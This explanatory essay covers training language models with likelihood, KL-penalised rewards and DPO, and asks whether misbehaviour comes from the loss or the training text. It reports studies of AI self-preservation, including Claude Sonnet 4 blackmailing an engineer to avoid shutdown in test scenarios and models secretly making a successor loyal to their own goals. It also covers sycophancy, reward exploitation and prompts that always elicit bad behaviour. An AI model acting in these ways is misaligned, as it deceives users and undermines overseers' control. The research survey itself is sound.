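Define a new distribution by multiplying the original probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

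Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When we put this into $J$, the terms with $p_0$ cancel, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows line by line:

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$. The best possible model is therefore $p^*$, the target distribution of this kind of training.

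Reward-weighted regression multiplies the corpus distribution by the same exponential factor. If the original model matches the corpus, this gives the same target as KL-penalized RL, though regression learns from weighted corpus text and RL learns from scored samples of the model's output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the original model as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the result for rewards from both human feedback and automatic checks, because the derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

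Suppose the original model produces bad output 2% of the time, and bad output has a reward of 0 while everything else has a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the good outputs gain a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so the new share of bad output is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 148.4} \approx 0.00014$$

or about 0.014%. The result depends heavily on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Share of bad output | Bad outputs per million |
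|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | about 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | about 2,800 |
| 0.2 | 0.014% | about 140 |
| 0.1 | 0.00009% | about 1 |

Lowering $\beta$ further is risky because small differences in reward then have large effects. If two good answers have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, a $\beta$ of 0.2 raises the probability of the first relative to the second by only about 5%. With no penalty at all, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite experiments on tasks including translation, summarisation and code, in which models trained for reward alone became less fluent and less varied.

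### Why the bad output never reaches zero

As long as rewards are finite and $\beta$ is positive, $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive too, so anything the original model could write remains possible at the optimum. In the example, reducing bad output from the optimal 0.014% to zero would barely lower the objective, from 0.99599 to 0.99596. A real training run could easily end up with more or less bad output than the exact solution.

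If the rule is strict, with $b(y)$ equal to 1 for acceptable text and 0 for unacceptable text, the target becomes $p_0(y)\,b(y)/Z$, which excludes every unacceptable text and keeps the others in their original proportions. Software can apply such a rule while the model is in use by discarding unacceptable answers and sampling again, but any that it fails to recognise will remain in the output.

In this example, if the reward depends only on the output, optimal training divides the odds of bad output by 148 for every prompt. So in a context where the original model would write bad output 99% of the time, the optimally trained model would still write it 40% of the time.

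Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a more general result about behaviour that training reduces but does not remove. They assume that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with some positive weight, however small. They also assume that the bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that its text stays measurably different from the good component's as the text gets longer. Under these assumptions, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. Reducing the bad component's weight makes the required prompt longer, but the length grows only with the logarithm of the reduction.

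The theorem follows from how likelihood models use context. Each new sentence is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, and enough evidence can outweigh any starting probability except zero. Wolf and colleagues show that adding a fixed introductory prompt or choosing the best of several samples also makes the required prompt longer, but does not rule it out.

How far this applies to real models depends on the mixture assumption. Wolf and colleagues found no natural way to extract the components from a model, so their experiments used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. Training could also change how a model responds to context rather than just reducing the weight of a component. The theorem does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such a prompt, and a limit on prompt length could rule it out. It also covers only the model itself, without outside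 filters. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to treat a low average rate of bad output as a guarantee for every context, and the KL-penalised optimum always leaves the positive weight that the theorem requires.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a reward model, a language model that keeps generating text, and a rather delicate algorithm to connect them. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for the optimum makes a shorter route possible. Read backwards, it assigns to any model the rewards for which that model would be optimal:

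$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Computing $Z$ would require a sum over all possible answers. But human comparisons depend only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

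At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The language model itself serves as the reward model, and developers can train it on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling new answers.

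In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. According to Lambert, several later comparisons found that DPO and its variants performed slightly worse. Developers of leading models still use them widely because they are simple, and Lambert thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among such algorithms.

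### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed since training began. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a probability of 50%, the rejected one with 40%, and everything else with 10%. After training, the preferred answer has fallen to 10% and the rejected one to 0.4%. The preferred answer is now 5 times less likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, so the ratio has grown 20-fold. With $\beta = 0.1$, this improves the loss from 0.693 to 0.554. But the model now gives other answers almost 90% of the time, and nobody has judged those answers.

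Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To study it in a simple setting, they trained models on a single prompt that asked the model to agree or disagree in one token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

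| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability mostly went to other ways of writing "yes". In the harmful cases, the two options had similar meanings.

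This happens because of how a model computes its scores. It represents the context as a list of numbers (a vector) and each token as another, and it scores a token by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5), where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis. The difference is (0, −1). Adding it to the context's vector lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged, and raises "Yes" by 0.5. The disagreement that "No" and "Never" share cancels in the subtraction, so the update does nothing to preserve it.

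The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make models safer. They had each model write two answers to each unsafe request, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT.

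Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would cause the fall by measuring how similar the model's internal vectors were for the two answers. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented it. This also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy of adding a likelihood term for the preferred answer.

A falling probability for preferred answers is not always a bad sign. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods. The models that gave preferred answers the highest probability recalled facts better, but they did not win the most comparisons on new prompts. Models with slightly lower probabilities gave more varied answers and had better results, up to a point. Open-ended tasks have many good answers besides the one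 in the dataset, so probability can shift to those without harm. The shift is more likely to be harmful in a refusal task.

The models wrote the answers in the refusal experiment themselves, so starting from a model's own output is not enough to prevent displacement. The team fixed the comparisons before training began. If it had kept sampling during training, the models would soon have produced the harmful answers that were gaining probability, and a judge could have given them low scores. Lambert mentions displacement as one possible reason methods that keep sampling can do better than ordinary DPO.

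### Does the output have to be the model's own?

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares training on fresh samples with training on a fixed set, keeping everything else the same. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to solve mathematics problems with less text. It generated eight answers to each question and trained only on those that were correct and below a length limit. When it kept generating new answers as it changed, its answers quickly became shorter and it stayed as accurate. Training on a fixed set filtered the same way made its answers only slightly shorter and substantially reduced its accuracy.

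In some settings, training a model on another model's output also helps less than training it on its own. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on comparisons between answers from a different model with 3 billion parameters. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training EuroLLM on its own answers had helped in 10 of 14 settings.

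The advantage depends on the task, however. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that DPO on a model's own answers worked better for mathematics and coding, while answers from other sources worked about 3% better for creative writing and personal recommendations. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently took the preferred answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one, so neither answer came from the model in training. The theory is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

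*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) raises a theoretical objection. When a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons scores a language model's new samples, the scores add no human judgement beyond what the comparisons already contained. The new samples are therefore redundant in the strict information-theoretic sense. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal language model without sampling.

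This objection is correct about what the data contain, but a fixed dataset can contain enough information and still be hard to learn from. The objection also stops applying when people compare the latest model's answers or a program tests them, because each new answer then comes with a new judgement, which adds information.

### People, AI judges and automatic checks

Rewards from people can cover anything people notice, from tone to factual errors, but human judgements vary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley report that the InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. When labellers disagree this often, no single reward can match all their preferences.

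An AI judge, which compares or scores answers using written principles or a rubric, is much cheaper. Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now contain comparisons judged by a strong model. The judge's biases affect these judgments. GPT-4, for example, tended to favour longer answers and answers like its own.

Automatic checks, such as running tests on code, need no reward model and avoid the fatigue that affects human raters, but they only cover tasks in which a program can recognise success. A test suite cannot measure whether an explanation is polite, for example.

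Reward training can amplify rare successes as well as suppress rare failures. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ set to 0.2, the optimal model solves a problem 97% of the time if the original model solved it 20% of the time. If the original model is right once in a million attempts, the optimal model is right only about 150 times in a million, and training would need around a million samples to find the first success. This is why developers usually teach a skill with supplied examples before they reward it.

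Modern models combine several sources of reward. Lambert describes the 2024 recipe for Tülu 3 as about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs, and automatic checks on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training relied far more on automatic checks. The model trained on reasoning problems until its results stopped improving, then went through more supervised fine-tuning and a final stage that mixed checks with reward models for general preferences. In a newer pattern, developers train specialists in different fields, then merge their skills into one model by training that model on its own output. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten.

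### Rewards during pretraining

All of these methods come after pretraining, when the model has already learned its habits from raw text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, tried rewarding the model earlier. At Meta, they developed Self-Improving Pretraining, which uses a finished model to help train a new one.

The method cuts each document into a prefix and a suffix of 128 tokens. The new model reads the prefix and writes one or more suffixes of its own. A second model, the rewriter, can produce an improved version of the original suffix. It has learned to copy safe suffixes and rewrite unsafe ones. It leaves the prefix unchanged, so the new model still sees unsafe text and learns to continue it safely. A judge then scores the original suffix, the rewrite and the new model's attempts for safety, factuality or general quality.

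In most experiments, the new model learned from the best and worst candidates through DPO, generating new attempts at every step. Some runs instead applied the likelihood loss to the best candidate. Early in training, the judge mostly chose the original or rewritten text. As the new model improved, the judge chose the model's own attempts more often.

The main results come from continued pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, with 16 attempts per prefix. In the run that rewarded factuality, the average factuality score rose from 42.3 before the extra training to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. In the run that rewarded safety, the safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, a relative gain of 18.5%. Compared with ordinary continued training on the same corpus, the gains were about 31% and 21%. Scores on standard tests of ability also rose slightly. Improving factuality did not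 improve safety, or vice versa, so a developer who wants both has to reward both.

Neither main result used the rewriter during training. Training by likelihood on rewritten suffixes, without the judge, still raised safety to 86.5, about two thirds of the full gain, but barely changed the quality of the text. Training on the model's own attempts without the judge gave the highest safety score, 99.5, because the model had collapsed into meaningless sequences of words and symbols, which this measure counts as safe.

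The team also trained the same model from scratch, with one attempt per prefix. The quality columns show how often a judge preferred its text to that of the original Llama model, which had received much more training.

| Training from scratch | Quality after ordinary text | Quality after unsafe text | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
| Pretraining on rewrites | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
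| Judge chooses between original and rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
| Judge chooses between rewrite and own attempt | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

Rewriting the text accounts for nearly all of the improvement in safety, while the judge and the model's own attempts mainly improve quality. The safety scores again need some caution, because part of a high score may reflect weak writing. The ordinary model trained from scratch scored 85.2, higher than the far more fluent Llama model at 76.9.

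The factuality results have a different weakness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both supplied the rewards during training and graded most of the tests, so the new model may partly have learned to give answers that gpt-oss-120b scores highly. The improvement was smaller but still clear on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge. Scores there rose from 22.4 to 27.7 on one measure and from 35.9 to 42.5 on another.

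Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than next-token prediction, especially when the model writes its own attempts. Comparing 16 attempts in pairs takes 120 judgements for a single prefix. They also tried comparing every attempt with one reference, which required fewer judgements but gave worse results. They argue that the extra computation could be worthwhile as computing power becomes more plentiful and new text runs out.

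The method also needs a post-trained model as the judge, since a base model would judge poorly. Tan and colleagues note that their 1.4-billion-parameter model became safer than the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and conclude that it was not simply copying a larger model. However, the judge in the safety runs was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already learned from human preferences. The new model receives its reward signal earlier than usual, but the human judgement in that signal still comes from another model's post-training.

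## Does the fault lie in the loss or in the text?

Meta's researchers rewrote unsafe web text and trained a model on the rewritten version with the ordinary next-token loss. This achieved about two thirds of the safety gain of their full method, which used judges and rewards. The result supports the main objection to going beyond likelihood, which is that the loss may be fine and models may write hoaxes and abuse only because developers train them on hoaxes and abuse. If so, likelihood is harmless as long as someone chooses the text well.

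Even a model trained on clean text would make some errors about facts missing from its sample. But most complaints about likelihood concern things that the corpus does contain, and for these the objection that the text is at fault is fairly strong. When developers move from pretraining to post-training, they usually change both the rule that updates the model and the material that this rule moves the model towards. We need to separate these two changes to assess the objection.

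| Update rule | Material that nobody has judged | Material that people, or models trained on their judgements, have judged |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Pretraining on unselected web text | Fine-tuning on good answers; pretraining on filtered text or added documents |
| Reward | Rewards for predicting the next words of ordinary text | Rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass a test |

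Raw likelihood is at the top left and RLHF at the bottom right, so comparing them can't show whether the change in the loss or the change in the text made the difference. Experiments at the top right and bottom left change only one of the two.

### A reward that carries no values

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the same task as pretraining. The model read the beginning of a text and reasoned in writing before predicting what came next, with eight attempts at each position. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matched the start of the real continuation and ended at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

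The team trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, concentrating on positions where a smaller model was unsure of the next token. On the hardest positions in new problems, the trained model predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting directly.

This reward depends only on the text. If the next word in a forum post is an insult, a model trained this way earns 1 for predicting it. This problem hardly arises with mathematics solutions, but the rule would be the same for any corpus.

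Such a reward can even amplify unwanted content more than likelihood does. In the corpus with 90% polite, 8% rude and 2% abusive replies, the expected reward for predicting a kind of reply is its share of the corpus. A model that matches the corpus gets an average reward of $0.90^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.817$, while one that always predicts a polite reply gets 0.9. The reward therefore favors polite replies in this corpus, which is welcome. But in a hostile thread where 60% of the replies are abusive, a model gets the highest average reward by predicting abuse every time, whereas likelihood training would teach it to predict abuse 60% of the time. A KL penalty could limit this shift, but Dong and colleagues didn't use one.

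*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, applied the idea to whole sentences. A second model compared the predicted sentence with the real text and gave a reward of 1 if the two had the same meaning. It did not assess whether the sentence was true or decent. With this training, a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters improved from 31.3% to 39.4% on a set of difficult science questions. Human preferences did affect this model through the text, because the team had masked personal information and removed low-quality pages before training.

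The choice of update rule still matters for ability. Dong and colleagues also trained their original model on the same mathematics corpus with the ordinary next-token loss, and its score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2 to 10.7. From the same starting point, Reinforcement Pre-Training raised the score to 56.3. The published solutions probably contain little of the long, exploratory reasoning that the model had learned to write, so training it to imitate them may have made it reason that way less. A reward can therefore help a model learn more from a text even if the reward contains no information about whether people want that text.

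### Reward training as likelihood on the model's successes

Rewards that do carry human judgement turn out to be closely related to likelihood training on judged text. Suppose each output has a reward of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Let $S$ be the probability that the model's output is acceptable, and let $p^+$ be the distribution of its acceptable outputs alone, so that $p^+(y) = p_\theta(y)/S$ for acceptable outputs and zero for the rest. The gradient of the expected reward is

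$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = S\sum_y p^+(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$$

Outputs with a reward of 0 drop out of the sum, and for the others $p_\theta(y)\,r(y)$ equals $S\,p^+(y)$. The sum on the right is the direction in which likelihood training on the model's own acceptable outputs would move it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem to this effect. Song and colleagues build on it to describe pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and suitable kinds of reinforcement learning with a single likelihood loss, where only the data differs.

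We can check this with the model that is abusive 2% of the time. If abuse has a reward of 0 and everything else has a reward of 1, then $S$ is 0.98, and the acceptable outputs are 91.8% polite and 8.2% rude. Likelihood training on those outputs lowers the raw score for abuse in proportion to 0.02, which is the model's probability of abuse (0.02) minus the share of abuse in the new text (0). The reward formula gives 0.0196, which is 0.02 times $S$. In both cases the probability of abuse falls because the acceptable replies gain probability and all the probabilities must sum to one.

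The factor $S$ matters when there are many prompts. Ordinary reward training weights each prompt by the model's success rate on it, so a problem the model solves half the time counts fifty times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. Dividing by $S$ gives all prompts equal weight in theory. In practice, the model must solve a problem at least once before it has anything to imitate, and with 16 attempts at the harder problem, it has only about a 15% chance of doing so.

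The derivation does not depend on who decides what is acceptable. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), which studies the same kind of training, defines a success as any output that meets some criterion, such as being correct or getting a positive human rating.

### Where the equivalence stops

The equation describes a single update, with samples from the current model. The update changes the model's outputs, which also changes the target. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classifies training methods by whether the target distribution changes during training. It stays the same in pretraining, in supervised fine-tuning and when a model copies a fixed teacher, but changes with the model in reinforcement learning.

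Under ideal conditions, the movement does no harm. Huang and colleagues show that the best small update leaves outputs with equal rewards in their original proportions. The target in the example would therefore remain 91.8% polite and 8.2% rude, the same target as likelihood training on the corpus with the abuse deleted.

Real updates rely on limited samples, and the sampling errors accumulate. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time. We sample ten answers, train the model until it matches their proportions, and repeat. The sample contains exactly five of each only about a quarter of the time. On average, the chance that two of the model's answers differ falls by a tenth each round, from 50% to 45% after the first, until the model gives only one answer. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this for repeated training on a model's own samples, under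 an assumption about how entropy varies with the model's parameters. A fixed corpus doesn't drift this way because the proportions of the two answers in it stay the same.

The equivalence also has limits when training directly lowers the probability of some outputs. Many algorithms subtract an average reward from each score, which gives failures a negative weight. If the samples come from the current model, the subtraction makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Song and colleagues point out that this may not hold for samples from an earlier model.

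Suppose the only saved answer to a prompt is abusive. Likelihood training on successes wouldn't change the model, because there are no successes to train on. Giving the abusive answer a weight of −1 would lower its probability without limit and shift that probability to other answers that nobody has judged. The update has no target distribution of good text. DPO carries a similar risk, and in the experiment on refusals, training made refusals less likely. Penalizing fixed examples therefore has an effect that likelihood training can't exactly reproduce, even with better-chosen text. According to Song and colleagues, the KL penalties in common algorithms, and the clipping that limits how far one update can go, may also break the exact correspondence.

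But changing the objective isn't always the better remedy. Song and colleagues used rewards to train a model with 0.76 billion parameters on mathematics problems while trying to stop it from forgetting other things. In some runs they mixed in between 0.2% and 5% of more general training text, and in others they added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. All five mixtures did better on a broad test of knowledge than any of the three penalties, and the strongest penalty substantially reduced the model's mathematical ability. The weaker penalties, though, gave more accurate code. These tests measured ability, so they show how well text can preserve what a model knows, but not how well it can improve a model's conduct.

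### Changing nothing except the text

The most direct test of the objection keeps the likelihood loss and changes only the text. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model was trained on the ordinary corpus. For another, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines, which removed 9.3% of the web text. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

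The team then gave the models scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Most scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents described situations like these. A separate set came from textbooks and had no matching synthetic documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

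| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models learned by next-token prediction, so the differences can't come from the loss. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The paper suggests this is because many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, while the filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI in such a situation.

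The advantage persisted after post-training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Developers may not need to restart training from the beginning. In a comparison of when the documents were added, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 13.2% with documents spread throughout pretraining and 15.2% with documents added only in the last 1% of it. The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout and to 47% with late documents.

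After post-training, the model trained on added documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. This doesn't fit the simple idea that models become what they read about. The paper speculates that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later.

With two options, a model that guesses will choose the misaligned one half the time, and the paper averaged over both orders of the options. The ordinary base model's 45% is therefore close to guessing. It suggests that the model had little preference for either action and doesn't mean that it would misbehave in 45% of real situations. These models were also too weak to carry out long tasks, in which their conduct would be judged by their actions.

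The comparison with post-training is also somewhat uneven. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with harmful user requests, whereas the synthetic documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, which the test measured. Training was expensive, so there was only one run per corpus. The added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

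The model with the ordinary corpus in that experiment came from an earlier project, where filtering worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of models that anyone can download. They compiled a list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the web text. A milder version used a classifier on the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

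To measure the effect without using dangerous material, they asked harmless questions about related biology. When the filtered models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did about as well as chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards in the comparison, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

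The objection that the fault lies in the text is largely right for facts like these. A likelihood model can't recite a laboratory technique it has never seen and can't infer. But the filtered models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. One of the post-training safeguards prevented this, though no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

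Filtering seems much less effective against bad conduct than against precise knowledge, and Maini and colleagues found that it made conduct slightly worse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because conduct depends on tendencies rather than knowledge. Precise knowledge comes from a few documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. A model does not need any particular fact to be rude or to attempt a harmful request, and it may learn to do either from many kinds of text.

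This explanation is plausible, but *Alignment Pretraining* complicates it. Choosing self-preservation over an instruction is a tendency, yet filtering discussion of AI out of the training data reduced such choices from 45% to 31%. Perhaps a tendency that depends on how people write about one subject is easier to filter out than general rudeness.

Adding text has uncertain effects too. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding synthetic documents full of false biology. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped the models guess.

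### Good actions with and without reasons

If likelihood training depends on well-chosen text, developers need to know what makes text well chosen. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this at Anthropic with older Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant took no such actions. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

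They then generated new answers to such scenarios with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to reflect on its values, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but in the new one it also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. A reviewer who checked only the assistant's actions would have seen no difference between the datasets. Because the likelihood loss applies to every word of an answer, the model could learn the explanations along with the actions.

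In an even smaller dataset, the users faced the dilemma and Claude advised them. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, with a misalignment rate of around 1%. It also gave better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The low rate depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without this step the misalignment rate was 19%.

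The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, all written in the style of pretraining text. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning. For example, they don't expect better documents to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards later in training.

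These experiments partly support the objection, since choosing the training text improved behaviour without changing the loss formula. But in both *Alignment Pretraining* and Anthropic's work, the text came from capable models that had already been through post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, among others. So although the new models learned by likelihood, some of the quality of their training text came from the earlier models' training with preferences and rewards.

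### A case in which better data was not enough

An experiment from August 2026 points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods. One task was to reduce sycophancy, here the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. To find out whether the improvement came from the data or the objective, the researchers repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. They scored each search by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result its best method closed.

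| What the agents could use | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Likelihood on existing public datasets | 6.0% |
| Likelihood on any text, including the model's own output | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any objective | 26.4% |

One addition to the objective quadrupled the score, while more freedom with the data did not improve it. The best unrestricted method also used a frozen copy of the model, but altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic and then trained the model to match the copy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data in this case.

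The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests, because the score is a geometric mean over several benchmarks and a very poor result on one pulls it down. Likelihood with free choice of text covered 37.0% of the distance on a test of sycophancy in feedback to users, but only 1.1% on a test of social sycophancy. The unrestricted method covered 67.7% and 33.3%, respectively.

A KL term can also be a form of likelihood training. If it measures the divergence of the model from the copy's distribution in the usual order, minimising it is the same as likelihood training on unlimited text written by the copy. The main difference is that the KL term uses the copy's probabilities for every possible next token, while a written sample shows only the token the copy chose. This extra detail helps when each method has only about 30 minutes on one processor. Chen and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning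 can't express what the KL term adds, but for a KL term in this order, it would be safer to say that fine-tuning conveys the same target less efficiently.

The rules also banned text from any larger model, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* relied on such text. The researchers did only one run for each restriction and didn't check whether the restricted methods worked on new tests. They call the experiment a case study, and it covers one failure in one small model.

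Another experiment in the same paper makes data look much more effective. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training examples, without changing the training method. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's score in an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some supervised training on alignment, so its final score wasn't due to the new examples alone.

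### What "other than raw likelihood" must mean

In principle, likelihood training can target any distribution of text, so the loss itself doesn't rule out any kind of good behaviour. If a developer has used rewards to produce a model whose behaviour people like, likelihood training on enough of that model's output would give a new model the same target. But the good output exists only because somebody rewarded it, so the new model still depends on human judgement.

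If people changed their minds about what they want from a language model while all existing text stayed the same, raw likelihood training would produce the same model as before, and so would rewards for predicting unselected text. A filter for abuse, a set of model answers or a reward based on preferences would have to change, because these depend on such judgement. "Other than raw likelihood" must therefore mean a signal that depends on what people want a model to say, whether developers supply it through text, labels or rewards. Requiring the signal to be a reward would include Reinforcement Pre-Training, whose reward does not depend on what people want, and exclude the documents that reduced misaligned choices to 9%.

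This definition makes the conclusion easier to defend but less dramatic, since a developer who carefully selects a corpus has already gone beyond raw likelihood. The practical question of where to apply the judgement remains. A model also makes mistakes that no corpus contains, so someone has to examine its output, but the update can still use the likelihood loss. A developer who repeatedly samples a model's answers, keeps the good ones and trains on them is already doing a simple form of reinforcement learning.

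## What happens when the substitute signal is wrong

A training signal can depend on what people want and still misrepresent it. Ratings, classifier scores and test results are proxies, and training pushes a model to score well on them even where they are wrong. Developers often discover these mistakes only after a model has learned to exploit them. So even though raw likelihood fails, a particular replacement isn't guaranteed to do better.

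### Optimising a proxy too hard

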